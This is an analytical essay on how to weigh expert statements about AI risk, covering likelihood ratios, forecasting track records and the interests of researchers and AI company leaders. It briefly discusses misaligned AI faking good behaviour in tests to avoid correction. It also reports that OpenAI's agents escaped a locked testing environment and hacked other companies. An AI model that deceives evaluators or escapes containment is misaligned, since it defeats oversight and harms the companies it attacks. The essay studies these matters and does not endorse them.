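| 90% | 95% | 19% | 33% |

A listener who thinks the second and third rows equally likely should expect researchers to dismiss the risk 55% of the time whether or not it is real, so the ratio is 1. The listener must therefore be sure which way the group leans even to move from 20% to 23%. The last row shows that a group can dismiss the risk nearly all the time and still be informative.

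People often mistake evidence that a group is biased for evidence that it is anti-reliable. One Econlib reader described doing this with global warming. The reader at first dismissed the people who warned about it as kooks whose views had nothing to do with the truth. After noticing that many of them also favoured redistributing income and subsidising research, and shouted down people who disagreed, the reader decided that their research was inversely correlated with the likelihood of global warming. These are at most reasons to think that they would give the same warnings whether or not the world was warming, not that they would give more warnings if it wasn't.

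The idea about money and risk is better because it connects the danger to the dismissals, but its flaw is that the listener can already see whether AI is very profitable. Suppose AI is 80% likely to become very profitable if it is dangerous and 40% likely if it isn't. Suppose researchers dismiss the risk 65% of the time if AI is very profitable and 40% of the time otherwise. Together these figures give the 60% and 50% above. But once the listener sees that AI is very profitable, the chance of a dismissal is 65% whether or not the risk is real, so the ratio is 1. On these figures, the profits themselves should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 33%, and the dismissals should not change it further.

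Dismissals would be a sign of danger only if the danger affected researchers in some way that the listener can't see. For example, worried researchers might leave the field, so that those who remain are unusually relaxed. Suppose that if AI is safe, 20 out of 100 researchers become worried and 10 of those leave, so that 11% of the remaining 90 are worried. If AI is dangerous, there is more evidence of danger, and 40 become worried. For the field to look more relaxed than it would if AI were safe, at least 33 of the 40 would have to leave. Many of them would presumably join safety organisations, where the listener could count them.

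Another way a group could be misleading comes from alignment researchers' own theories. A capable AI system with bad goals might behave well in tests to avoid correction. Researchers who judge systems by their behaviour might then find the most dangerous ones the most reassuring. This is probably the best candidate, because the danger would directly affect the evidence that researchers rely on. But it would apply only to people who rely mainly on such tests, and only if dangerous systems passed them more often than harmless ones.

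A machine learning researcher who treats alignment researchers' warnings as a sign of safety would need a mechanism too. They could argue that harmless AI makes a lot of money and that some of that money pays for safety work, which produces more warnings. This argument has the same flaw, because anyone can see the money directly. If alignment researchers would give the same warnings whatever the facts, that is a reason to ignore the warnings, but not to feel safer.

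### What would show it

The best evidence would be a list of suspected hazards from past technologies, including both those that turned out to be real and those that didn't. If machine learning researchers had dismissed the real ones more often than the others, that would suggest they are anti-reliable. If they had dismissed 60% of the real hazards and 50% of the others, detecting the difference with the usual statistical confidence would take nearly 400 hazards of each kind, and nobody has such a list. If they had dismissed 75% of the real hazards and 25% of the others, about 15 of each kind would be enough. Extreme anti-reliability would therefore be fairly easy to detect, whereas mild anti-reliability would be almost impossible to detect and would hardly change anyone's estimate. Anyone who wants to bet against a group, or give its opinion a negative weight when combining estimates, needs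 such a record first.

The surveys contain one result that an anti-reliable group might produce. Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI respondents came to expect powerful AI much sooner, yet their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell. If faster progress makes AI more dangerous, their average worry fell as the danger grew. But the median didn't move, and a single change in an average could have many causes. More recent signs of support for slower development suggest the opposite pattern.

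Treating dismissals as confirmation without better evidence could also stop a community from learning from outsiders. Piovarchy describes people with unusual beliefs and demanding values who think nearly everyone else has some moral or intellectual failing. When most of society disagrees with them, they blame that failing and become more confident, although the disagreement is evidence that they are wrong. Piovarchy thinks someone who suspects a field of bias does better to correct for the bias or look for independent evidence than to react against whatever the field says.

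### Counting both answers

People who treat a dismissal as a sign of danger must also treat an endorsement as a sign of safety. This follows from what LessWrong users call conservation of expected evidence: the estimates you might hold after hearing the evidence, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the estimate you hold now. In the 60% and 50% example, a listener who starts at 20% should expect a dismissal 52% of the time and an endorsement 48%. A dismissal would raise their estimate to 23.1% and an endorsement would lower it to 16.7%, for a weighted average of 20%.

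Anyone who counts a machine learning researcher's dismissal of AI risk as a sign of danger must count an endorsement of the concern as a sign of safety. If LeCun's dismissal raises their estimate of the risk, Hinton's and Bengio's signatures on the 2023 statement should lower it, unless they can explain why they treat the three researchers differently. Someone who takes both the dismissal and the signatures as evidence of danger will become more worried whatever these researchers say, and if they can predict that, they should be more worried already.

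Readers of Alexander's post disagreed about whether treating a person's assertion as evidence against it breaks this rule. One thought it usually does. Another replied that a pathological liar's statements can be evidence against themselves as long as the maths is right. The second reader is correct, since the 60% and 50% example obeys the rule exactly, but people do break the rule when they reverse only the answers they dislike.

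The rule also applies to how AI systems behave in tests. An alignment researcher who suspects that good behaviour is pretence can reasonably be alarmed by a failed test and almost unmoved by a passed one, but they can't treat both as signs of danger. Suppose a dangerous system would visibly misbehave in 10% of tests and a safe one in 1%. If the researcher initially puts the chance that the system is dangerous at 20%, one case of misbehaviour would raise it to 71%, while one passed test would lower it only to 18.5%. If they instead think that passing is suspicious because dangerous systems pass more often than safe ones, they have to find failures reassuring.

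Silence complicates the rule a little. Researchers can dismiss the risk, say it is real, or say nothing. A listener could consistently treat both of the first two responses as signs of danger if they treated silence as a sign of safety. They might think, for instance, that researchers discuss the risk only when it has some basis. But then they should have been reassured when hardly anyone in machine learning mentioned the subject.

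## Checking the forecasting record of both sides

Machine learning researchers have made many forecasts of what AI would be able to do by a given date, and many of those dates have now passed. Alignment researchers have made such forecasts too, though seldom in a form that anyone can score. Nobody has a list of past hazards that would show how well machine learning researchers recognise real dangers, so these records are the best available check on whether either group's opinions about AI vary with the truth.

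Forecasting records are only a proxy for judgement about risk. To predict when AI will win a maths contest, you need to know how quickly current methods are improving. To judge whether AI could cause a catastrophe, you also need a view on what goals AI systems will have and whether people could stop them. Someone could therefore be good at predicting progress but bad at judging risk. The two skills are connected mainly through timing, because a person who expects powerful AI to arrive much later than it will tends to think of the danger as distant.

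### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each event, you square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), and then you average the squares across all events. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

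Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts from the first ESPAI in this way. In that survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. Levermore judged that ten had become feasible by February 2023, and gave the median forecasts a score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if every forecast had been 1.5 times further away (about 0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29). The respondents therefore seem to have had the overall pace about right.

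The forecasts were less accurate about which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got a much worse score, 0.31, but his figures imply an average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles. The forecasts contained some information about the order, but not much.

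The respondents had given at least even odds to four of the ten tasks that Levermore counted as done, and to four of the 22 that he didn't. They were thus 2.2 times as likely to have given even odds or better to a task that was done as to one that wasn't. This likelihood ratio makes them an informative group by the definition used here, but it rests on eight tasks and could easily be luck. Levermore also rounded probabilities down when a date fell between two forecasts, which probably made the respondents look somewhat worse than they were.

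### Six tasks chosen by a rule

Choosing examples after the results are in can make forecasters look brilliant or foolish, so it is fairer to pick the questions by a rule that ignores the results. The rule here is to take the three tasks with the earliest median forecast dates in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and the three with the latest. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the equivalent dates from the 2022 survey and the outcomes up to 2023.

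| Task | Even odds, 2016 survey | Even odds, 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds, a video game | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects into classes | Late 2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the bestseller list | 2046 | 2032 | Open |
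| Match the best students in the Putnam maths competition | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Probably by 2026 |

The last two outcomes need some explanation. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and in November 2026 mathematicians used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, so a student contest can't be beyond its ability. The theorem task also requires AI to come up with the theorems and work without help, so a strict grader might not count it as done yet. But the forecast of 2066 would be about right only if meeting those requirements took another forty years.

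The respondents' 2016 forecasts were right about poker, slightly too early for images and at least three years too early for Angry Birds. They were decades too late for the Putnam and, very likely, for theorems. The 2022 forecasts were too late for four tasks, including two that AI had already done, and not clearly too early for any. The Angry Birds forecasts are hard to judge after 2023, because AI Impacts asked when a leading lab *could* do each task within a year if it chose to, and leading labs have little reason to try.

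Alexander graded all 32 tasks and found much the same contrast. He counted six of the 2016 forecasts as too early and six as too late, although a strict reading of his table gives eight too early. He counted nine of the 2022 forecasts as too late and none as too early. Respondents had given eight of those nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon.

ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed, achieved five more of the tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. These five are perhaps a fairer test than the tasks AI had already done, since people asked about those might have assumed they had misunderstood the question. The gradings are subjective (Alexander's own two tables disagree about whether AI had done two of the tasks), but no reasonable regrading would make these forecasts accurate.

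Alexander suspects that respondents were judging how hard each task sounded instead of forecasting when it would be achieved. In both surveys, they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten years away and hard ones much further off. Over the six years between surveys, forecasts of fixed dates would have stayed the same unless something new had happened, whereas pure judgments of difficulty would have moved six years later. The median movement was three years. The good results in 2016 may therefore have been partly luck, because middling tasks happened to be about six years away at the time.

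In the 2023 survey, respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Mathematics was among the exceptions. Grace and colleagues had added a new task, solving a long-standing unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. Respondents expected AI to write a bestseller about twenty years before it could do that or prove publishable theorems. Among those who answered with dates, the bestseller forecast moved about six years earlier during ChatGPT's first year, while the theorem forecast did not change. Three years later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem.

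### When machines will outdo humans at everything

The forecasts that matter most for AI risk are about much more general abilities, and those forecasts have changed a great deal. Grace and colleagues give the following dates for a 50% chance that machines could outperform people.

| Survey | At every task | In every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

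The answers to these two nearly equivalent questions differed by about seventy years in 2023 and by more in the earlier surveys. Respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they answered the question about all occupations, and only the question about tasks told them to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Neither difference between the questions seems big enough to justify the gap.

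Forecasts also depended on whether people answered with dates or with probabilities. In 2023, people who named the year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of surpassing humans at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for particular years implied 34 years. The 2016 task forecasts, which covered the ten years to 2026, show the same effect. People who gave dates expected 28 of the 32 tasks to have at least an even chance of being done by then, whereas people who gave probabilities put only 16 at 50% or more. The second group's probabilities add up to about 13 tasks done by 2026. By Alexander's count, AI had already done 11 by 2023, so the second group looks too cautious.

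Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, gave reasons to expect better forecasts. Progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, they noted, and averaging many people's forecasts removes some of the individual error. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as when a change in wording moves the whole group's forecasts by decades.

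The jump from 2060 to 2047 is harder to interpret. Moving the date earlier made sense, since the researchers had just seen ChatGPT and would be worse guides if they ignored such evidence. But the forecast had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, when AI also improved enormously. A listener should probably treat 2047 as little more than a sign that machine learning researchers thought such machines possible within a few decades.

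### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

ESPAI respondents had no rivals answering the same questions, so their record can't show whether anyone else would have done better. In the XPT, rival groups did answer the same questions. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported results for the first 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. Those 38 covered AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons.

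Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
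| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. All four questions depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so the outcomes are closer to a single surprise than to four. A combined ratio of two or three in favor of the experts' view of AI progress is therefore more reasonable than the product of the four ratios, about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence.

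The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts may have expected more from new technology in general, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

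The typical participant in either group easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of current trends. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on those. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not enough to show an advantage over predicting that trends would continue.

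The most important result for judging AI risk is that accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. The most accurate participants weren't noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. This counts equally against the claim that good forecasters have shown the risk to be tiny and the claim that being right about AI progress vindicates the worriers. The evidence is weak, however, because the participants were all fairly skilled, which makes a correlation hard to detect, and only some of the 38 questions related to AI.

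### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

LEAP's experts have a shorter forecasting record, but one of their forecasts has already come true. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about fourteen years before that deadline.

A 60% forecast isn't a mistake when the event happens, but the timing is more surprising. If the experts had assumed the same yearly chance of a solution throughout the period, their 60% would have implied only about an 8% chance of one by November 2026. Most of them probably expected progress to speed up later, which would make the implied chance even lower.

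A quarter of the panel's experts gave this outcome a probability of at least 81%, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. An expert who said 81% therefore considered it about 2.7 times as likely as one who said 30%. A listener should now give more weight to the experts who expected fast progress, but only somewhat more, because this is a single event.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026, and shows that expectations were rising before the proof. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. In nine months, the mean expected rating among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two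 groups. Still, 74% of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

In the same wave, the institute asked panellists about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Panellists gave a metaprediction, estimating when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI had arrived rather than when it would arrive. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in about 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. These dates could be later than the panellists' own dates for AGI, since a majority may be slow to agree.

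Panellists also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected the figure to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, though it measured that rate at 50% reliability. If the 80% figure has grown as fast, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

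### What alignment researchers predicted

Alignment researchers should face the same test, with questions chosen by a rule and errors counted in both directions. Nobody has done this properly. The best-known attempt is a 2022 critical review of Yudkowsky's record by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers, because a dramatic and overconfident prediction about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career.

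For example, Yudkowsky came to believe in his youth that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel thinks this is more telling than an ordinary youthful mistake, because Yudkowsky devoted years to the danger and because the prediction closely resembles his current one about AI. Yudkowsky was also confident early on that AI would leap suddenly from modest to overwhelming ability. Garfinkel objects mainly that the arguments available at the time had large gaps and couldn't justify so much confidence.

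Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked, and later wrote that he should have explained how he chose them. After reading the replies, he said he might drop one of them. We therefore can't use his review to estimate what share of Yudkowsky's predictions failed, but it does show that at least one confident prediction of doom was wrong.

One critic replied that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that other people look better only because they never made big claims. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should still defer to the general direction of his views, since many others had moved towards them over the previous decade. Garfinkel answered that originality and accuracy are different things. The first person to take an idea seriously may have been unusually perceptive, or may just have been too confident too soon.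 He also thought that most of his readers already took AI risk seriously, and needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

Garfinkel has the stronger argument about probabilities. Other people's shift towards Yudkowsky's view is good evidence only if they changed their minds for independent reasons, and many of them had learned about the subject from him. But the critic was right that this kind of review puts people who publish their unadjusted impressions at a disadvantage, because those impressions will look more extreme than a modest person's estimates even if the two have equally good judgement.

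Daniel Kokotajlo has a better record. He leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group worried about AI risk, and in 2021 he wrote a year-by-year scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* splits the entries for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and grades 19 of them as totally correct. By its yearly figures, another nine were partly correct or ambiguous and seven were wrong. The share graded totally correct fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024, as one would expect when a forecast reaches further ahead.

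This is impressive for a scenario that Kokotajlo offered as only one way things might go. But he attached no probabilities to his predictions, so they have no Brier score, and nobody asked machine learning researchers to make the same predictions. The selection problem is also the opposite of Garfinkel's. People grade a scenario when it seems to have come true, and many less successful scenarios by worried authors have probably gone ungraded.

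On one question, prominent alignment researchers did give probabilities that we can compare with other people's. In early 2022, Christiano put the chance that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. The XPT's experts later gave 8.6% and its superforecasters 2.3%. Yudkowsky's forecast was the most accurate of the four, though he still thought AI would probably fail.

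The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly, moving them to later dates during 2025. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's November 2026 update shortened the forecasts sharply again. It forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

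Changes in both directions are a good sign, because someone who only moved one way would be ignoring evidence or adjusting too slowly. But these changes don't show that the forecasts are accurate. If the group shortens its dates every few months as the predicted year approaches, it should ask whether it could have predicted the next change. If 2027 passes without such an AI, the forecast should count as a miss, as the Angry Birds forecast does.

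### Correcting a group that is always late

A listener can correct a constant bias in dates just as in percentages. If a group of forecasters always expects things to take twice as long as they do, the listener can halve its estimates. No such correction works for a group that answers "ten years" to every question, because its answer doesn't depend on what was asked.

| Actual wait | First group's forecast | Half of that forecast | Second group's forecast |
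|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10 years | 20 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 20 years | 40 years | 20 years | 10 years |

One group always forecasts twice the actual wait, so it never gets the date right. The other always answers ten years and is right one time in three. A listener who knows about the doubling can halve the first group's forecasts and be right every time, but no correction to the constant answer of ten years can achieve that.

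Real groups are never so regular, but an approximate correction can still help. If the events a group predicted have taken between a third and three quarters as long to happen as it expected, and half as long on average, then a new forecast of 20 years suggests a wait of roughly 7 to 15 years, with 10 as the best guess.

ESPAI respondents don't fit even this looser pattern. For the tasks in the 2016 table, the actual wait divided by the forecast wait was 1.0 for poker, about 1.1 for images, more than 1.7 for Angry Birds, less than 0.3 for the Putnam and probably about 0.2 for theorems. Multiplying every forecast wait by the same factor wouldn't fix all of these errors, which is also why Levermore found that moving every forecast in either direction made the score worse.

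Correcting the forecasts by type of task looks more promising. Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Since then, results in mathematics have been far ahead of the 2016 forecasts. So it seems reasonable to bring forward machine learning researchers' dates for intellectual work and to leave their dates for physical work alone or push them back. But this rule comes from the outcomes it explains, so it needs testing on forecasts that haven't yet come due.

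If experts expected AI progress to be slower than it was, that justifies correcting the part of their risk estimate that depends on speed, but not multiplying the whole estimate by some factor. With LEAP's figures, the correction gives more weight to the 10% chance of catastrophe after rapid progress and less to the 2% chance after slow progress. The experts' record on benchmarks gives no reason to change either figure.

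### The forecast nobody can score

Nobody, including Yudkowsky, LeCun and every superforecaster, has a track record of forecasting existential catastrophe, because one hasn't happened. If one does, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts.

Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the group that gave the lower risk estimate. Suppose one group says there is a 5% chance of catastrophe by then and another says 25%. The first group gives a safe outcome a probability of 95% and the second gives it 75%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.27. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally credible would end up 56% confident in the lower one. The few safe years since ChatGPT's release are much weaker evidence.

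Forecasts about how AI systems behave would be a closer proxy than forecasts about how capable they are, and a few of these can be checked soon. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. Of the respondents, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and only 20% thought it likely or very likely. That is a pessimistic answer to a question important to alignment research, and it can be checked within about two years. The check would be more useful if alignment researchers had given their own probabilities for the same question.

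## Weighing statements by people with something to gain or lose

Nobody has a record of forecasting existential catastrophes, so when a well-known person warns about AI or dismisses the danger, listeners often ask what that person stands to gain. The answer affects how much listeners should learn from the statement, but not whether it is true. People with a stake may make the statement even if it is false.

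Suppose a researcher whose salary depends on building AI would publicly endorse the concern about existential risk 20% of the time if the risk is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. An endorsement is then four times as likely if the risk is real, so it raises a listener's estimate that the risk is real from 20% to 50%. Silence or denial is about 0.84 times as likely (80/95), so it lowers the estimate only to 17%. As with Finley's tornado warnings, the rare response changes the estimate far more than the usual one.

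Such an endorsement is a statement against interest, meaning a claim that would lose the speaker money, standing or power if people believed it. Its strength as evidence comes from the 5%, which is low because few people will accept such a loss to say something they have no good reason to believe. If the researcher would also gain fame by speaking out, the figures might be 30% and 15%, and the ratio would fall to 2. Accepting a loss shows only that the speaker is sincere, and people have given up careers for beliefs that turned out to be false.

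### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 years away, but he no longer believed that. Later that month, as TIME reported, he signed the statement on extinction. He gave up a job and cast doubt on the value of his life's work. But he was 75, so the lost salary mattered less than it would have to a younger researcher, and his warnings brought him a lot of attention.

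Bengio was also among the top researchers who supported the 2023 call for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems (*What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). He was a university professor, so no AI company was paying him to be worried, and he risked annoying colleagues whose work he was asking to interrupt. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safer AI, which will raise money more easily if donors think that ordinary AI is dangerous. His warnings from 2023 are therefore better evidence than similar warnings he makes now.

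Both men changed their minds, so we know their opinions respond to something. They were responding in large part to the progress of language models, which everyone could see. A listener who has already taken that progress into account should give the two changes of mind less weight, though they still show how people with decades of experience interpreted it.

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, then left to start his own AI company. Fear of extinction could have led to rules that hurt either company, so dismissing the risk suited his interests throughout. He has also held this view for many years, and would probably have expressed it whoever paid him. Either way, the likelihood ratio of one more dismissal from him is close to 1. His view that language models alone won't lead to human-level AI was better evidence while he worked at Meta, because Meta was spending heavily on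 such models. It is now a selling point for his company, which is trying a different approach. If he gives an argument, a listener can assess it directly, whatever his interests.

### The letter from inside the companies

Employees of AI companies seem well placed to make statements against their own interest, and more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

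Many of the employees who signed the letter risked little by doing so. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. Mowshowitz also quotes a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Signing may have been easiest at Anthropic, or worried people may be more likely to work there. Either way, a signature from a Google employee is probably better evidence than one from an Anthropic employee.

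In a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the day of publication, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous. Some may simply value their privacy, but others presumably worried about what an employer or colleague would think. Anonymity removed most of that risk, so their signatures are weaker evidence than they would have been with names attached.

The companies had little to lose from the request. *Pacing the Frontier* points out that competition pressures every company not to slow down alone. If a government made all of them slow down together, none would lose ground to the others, and all might prefer that to an expensive race. The signers requested only the tools to carry out a slowdown, not a slowdown itself. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers drafted the statement well, because they avoided spelling out the existential threat and so allowed people to sign without accepting a particular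 view of the risk. Nate Soares complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or the replacement of humanity.

The signers' comments cover much of that range. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. The letter is still decent evidence that many insiders think AI development could get out of control.

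The measures that people in the industry will ask for are a better guide to how much they are willing to give up. In 2023, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign the call for a pause, which would have stopped some of the industry's work. He was starting a rival company that year and had more to gain than most from a pause by the leading companies. Within months, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction, which proposed no restrictions.

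Some individuals have given up more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had signed the July letter, resigned in September, when the company was about to hold the largest stock market flotation in history. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). It isn't clear how many shares he kept, but it is hard to see his resignation as a way to get rich, and it is more informative than a signature.

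### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

It is harder to tell whether Amodei's own warnings are against his interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how quickly companies can use one model to build the next. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that he also wants the government to be able to block training or releases. They point out that most businesses have always fought limits on competition, whereas AI companies are begging for limits, and conclude that "maybe we should believe them."

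David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means regulation that ends up serving the companies it should restrain. In his view, the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small developers can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion and all of it for a start-up that brings in $50 million. The large company might therefore welcome the rule despite the cost.

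This fits some of the proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments may well cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. The compulsory wait would most hurt companies whose models are good enough to speed up their own research, including Anthropic. But if rivals had to wait too, Anthropic might slow down but keep its lead. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. A rule that burdened the developers of such models could help Anthropic and still be justified.

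Anthropic's safety arguments have coincided with its commercial interests before. In the summer of 2026, many AI companies signed a letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download, but Anthropic didn't (Willison, 2026). Amodei warned that such models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of a rival's. He said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. The danger may be real, but since Anthropic sells access to closed models, we would expect it to raise this concern more readily than one that hurt its sales.

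Investors don't seem to have thought that the November proposals would hurt the company. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put its value at $1.5 trillion on 18 November, 12 days before the essay appeared. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay, adding more than $100 billion to the company's value. The essay may not have caused the rise, since Anthropic announced the same day that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack encryption standards, which advertised how capable they were. Investors may also have doubted that Congress would pass anything. But if they had seen the essay as a serious threat to profits, the price would probably have fallen.

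Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that extinction warnings had increased investment. One morning's trading doesn't overturn that finding, but it makes it harder to assume that such warnings are bad for business.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Some of its recent sacrifices are public. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compared this to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside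 group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in a close race, but a much smaller one than the wait Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

Speaking out may also be politically damaging. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, October 2026) reported that lawmakers had begun to see AI company leaders as a serious political liability. Amodei complained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic's advocacy had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

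The ratio a listener assigns to Amodei's warning depends on how they weigh these considerations. The table shows three possibilities, each starting from an estimate of 20%.

| How the listener sees the warning | Chance of it if the risk is real | Chance of it if the risk isn't real | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It mostly hurts him | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% |
| It hurts and helps him | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 29% |
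| He would give it anyway | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |

The ratio in the last row could be close to 1 even if Amodei's warnings are completely sincere. He was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before he had a company to protect, so money can't be the original source of his concern. But someone who has been worried for ten years, and who helped found a company because of it, will probably keep issuing warnings unless the evidence of safety becomes overwhelming.

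His change of position is more informative. In September he wrote that slowing AI down had made little sense in 2023 but was now necessary. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that escaped from OpenAI had behaved like a fanatical collective. Outsiders can weigh most of that for themselves, but they can't see the companies' unreleased models, which many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly think are too dangerous to release. Nearly all the people who know most about those models have a large stake in how the public sees them, so ignoring everyone with a stake would mean losing most of the inside information.

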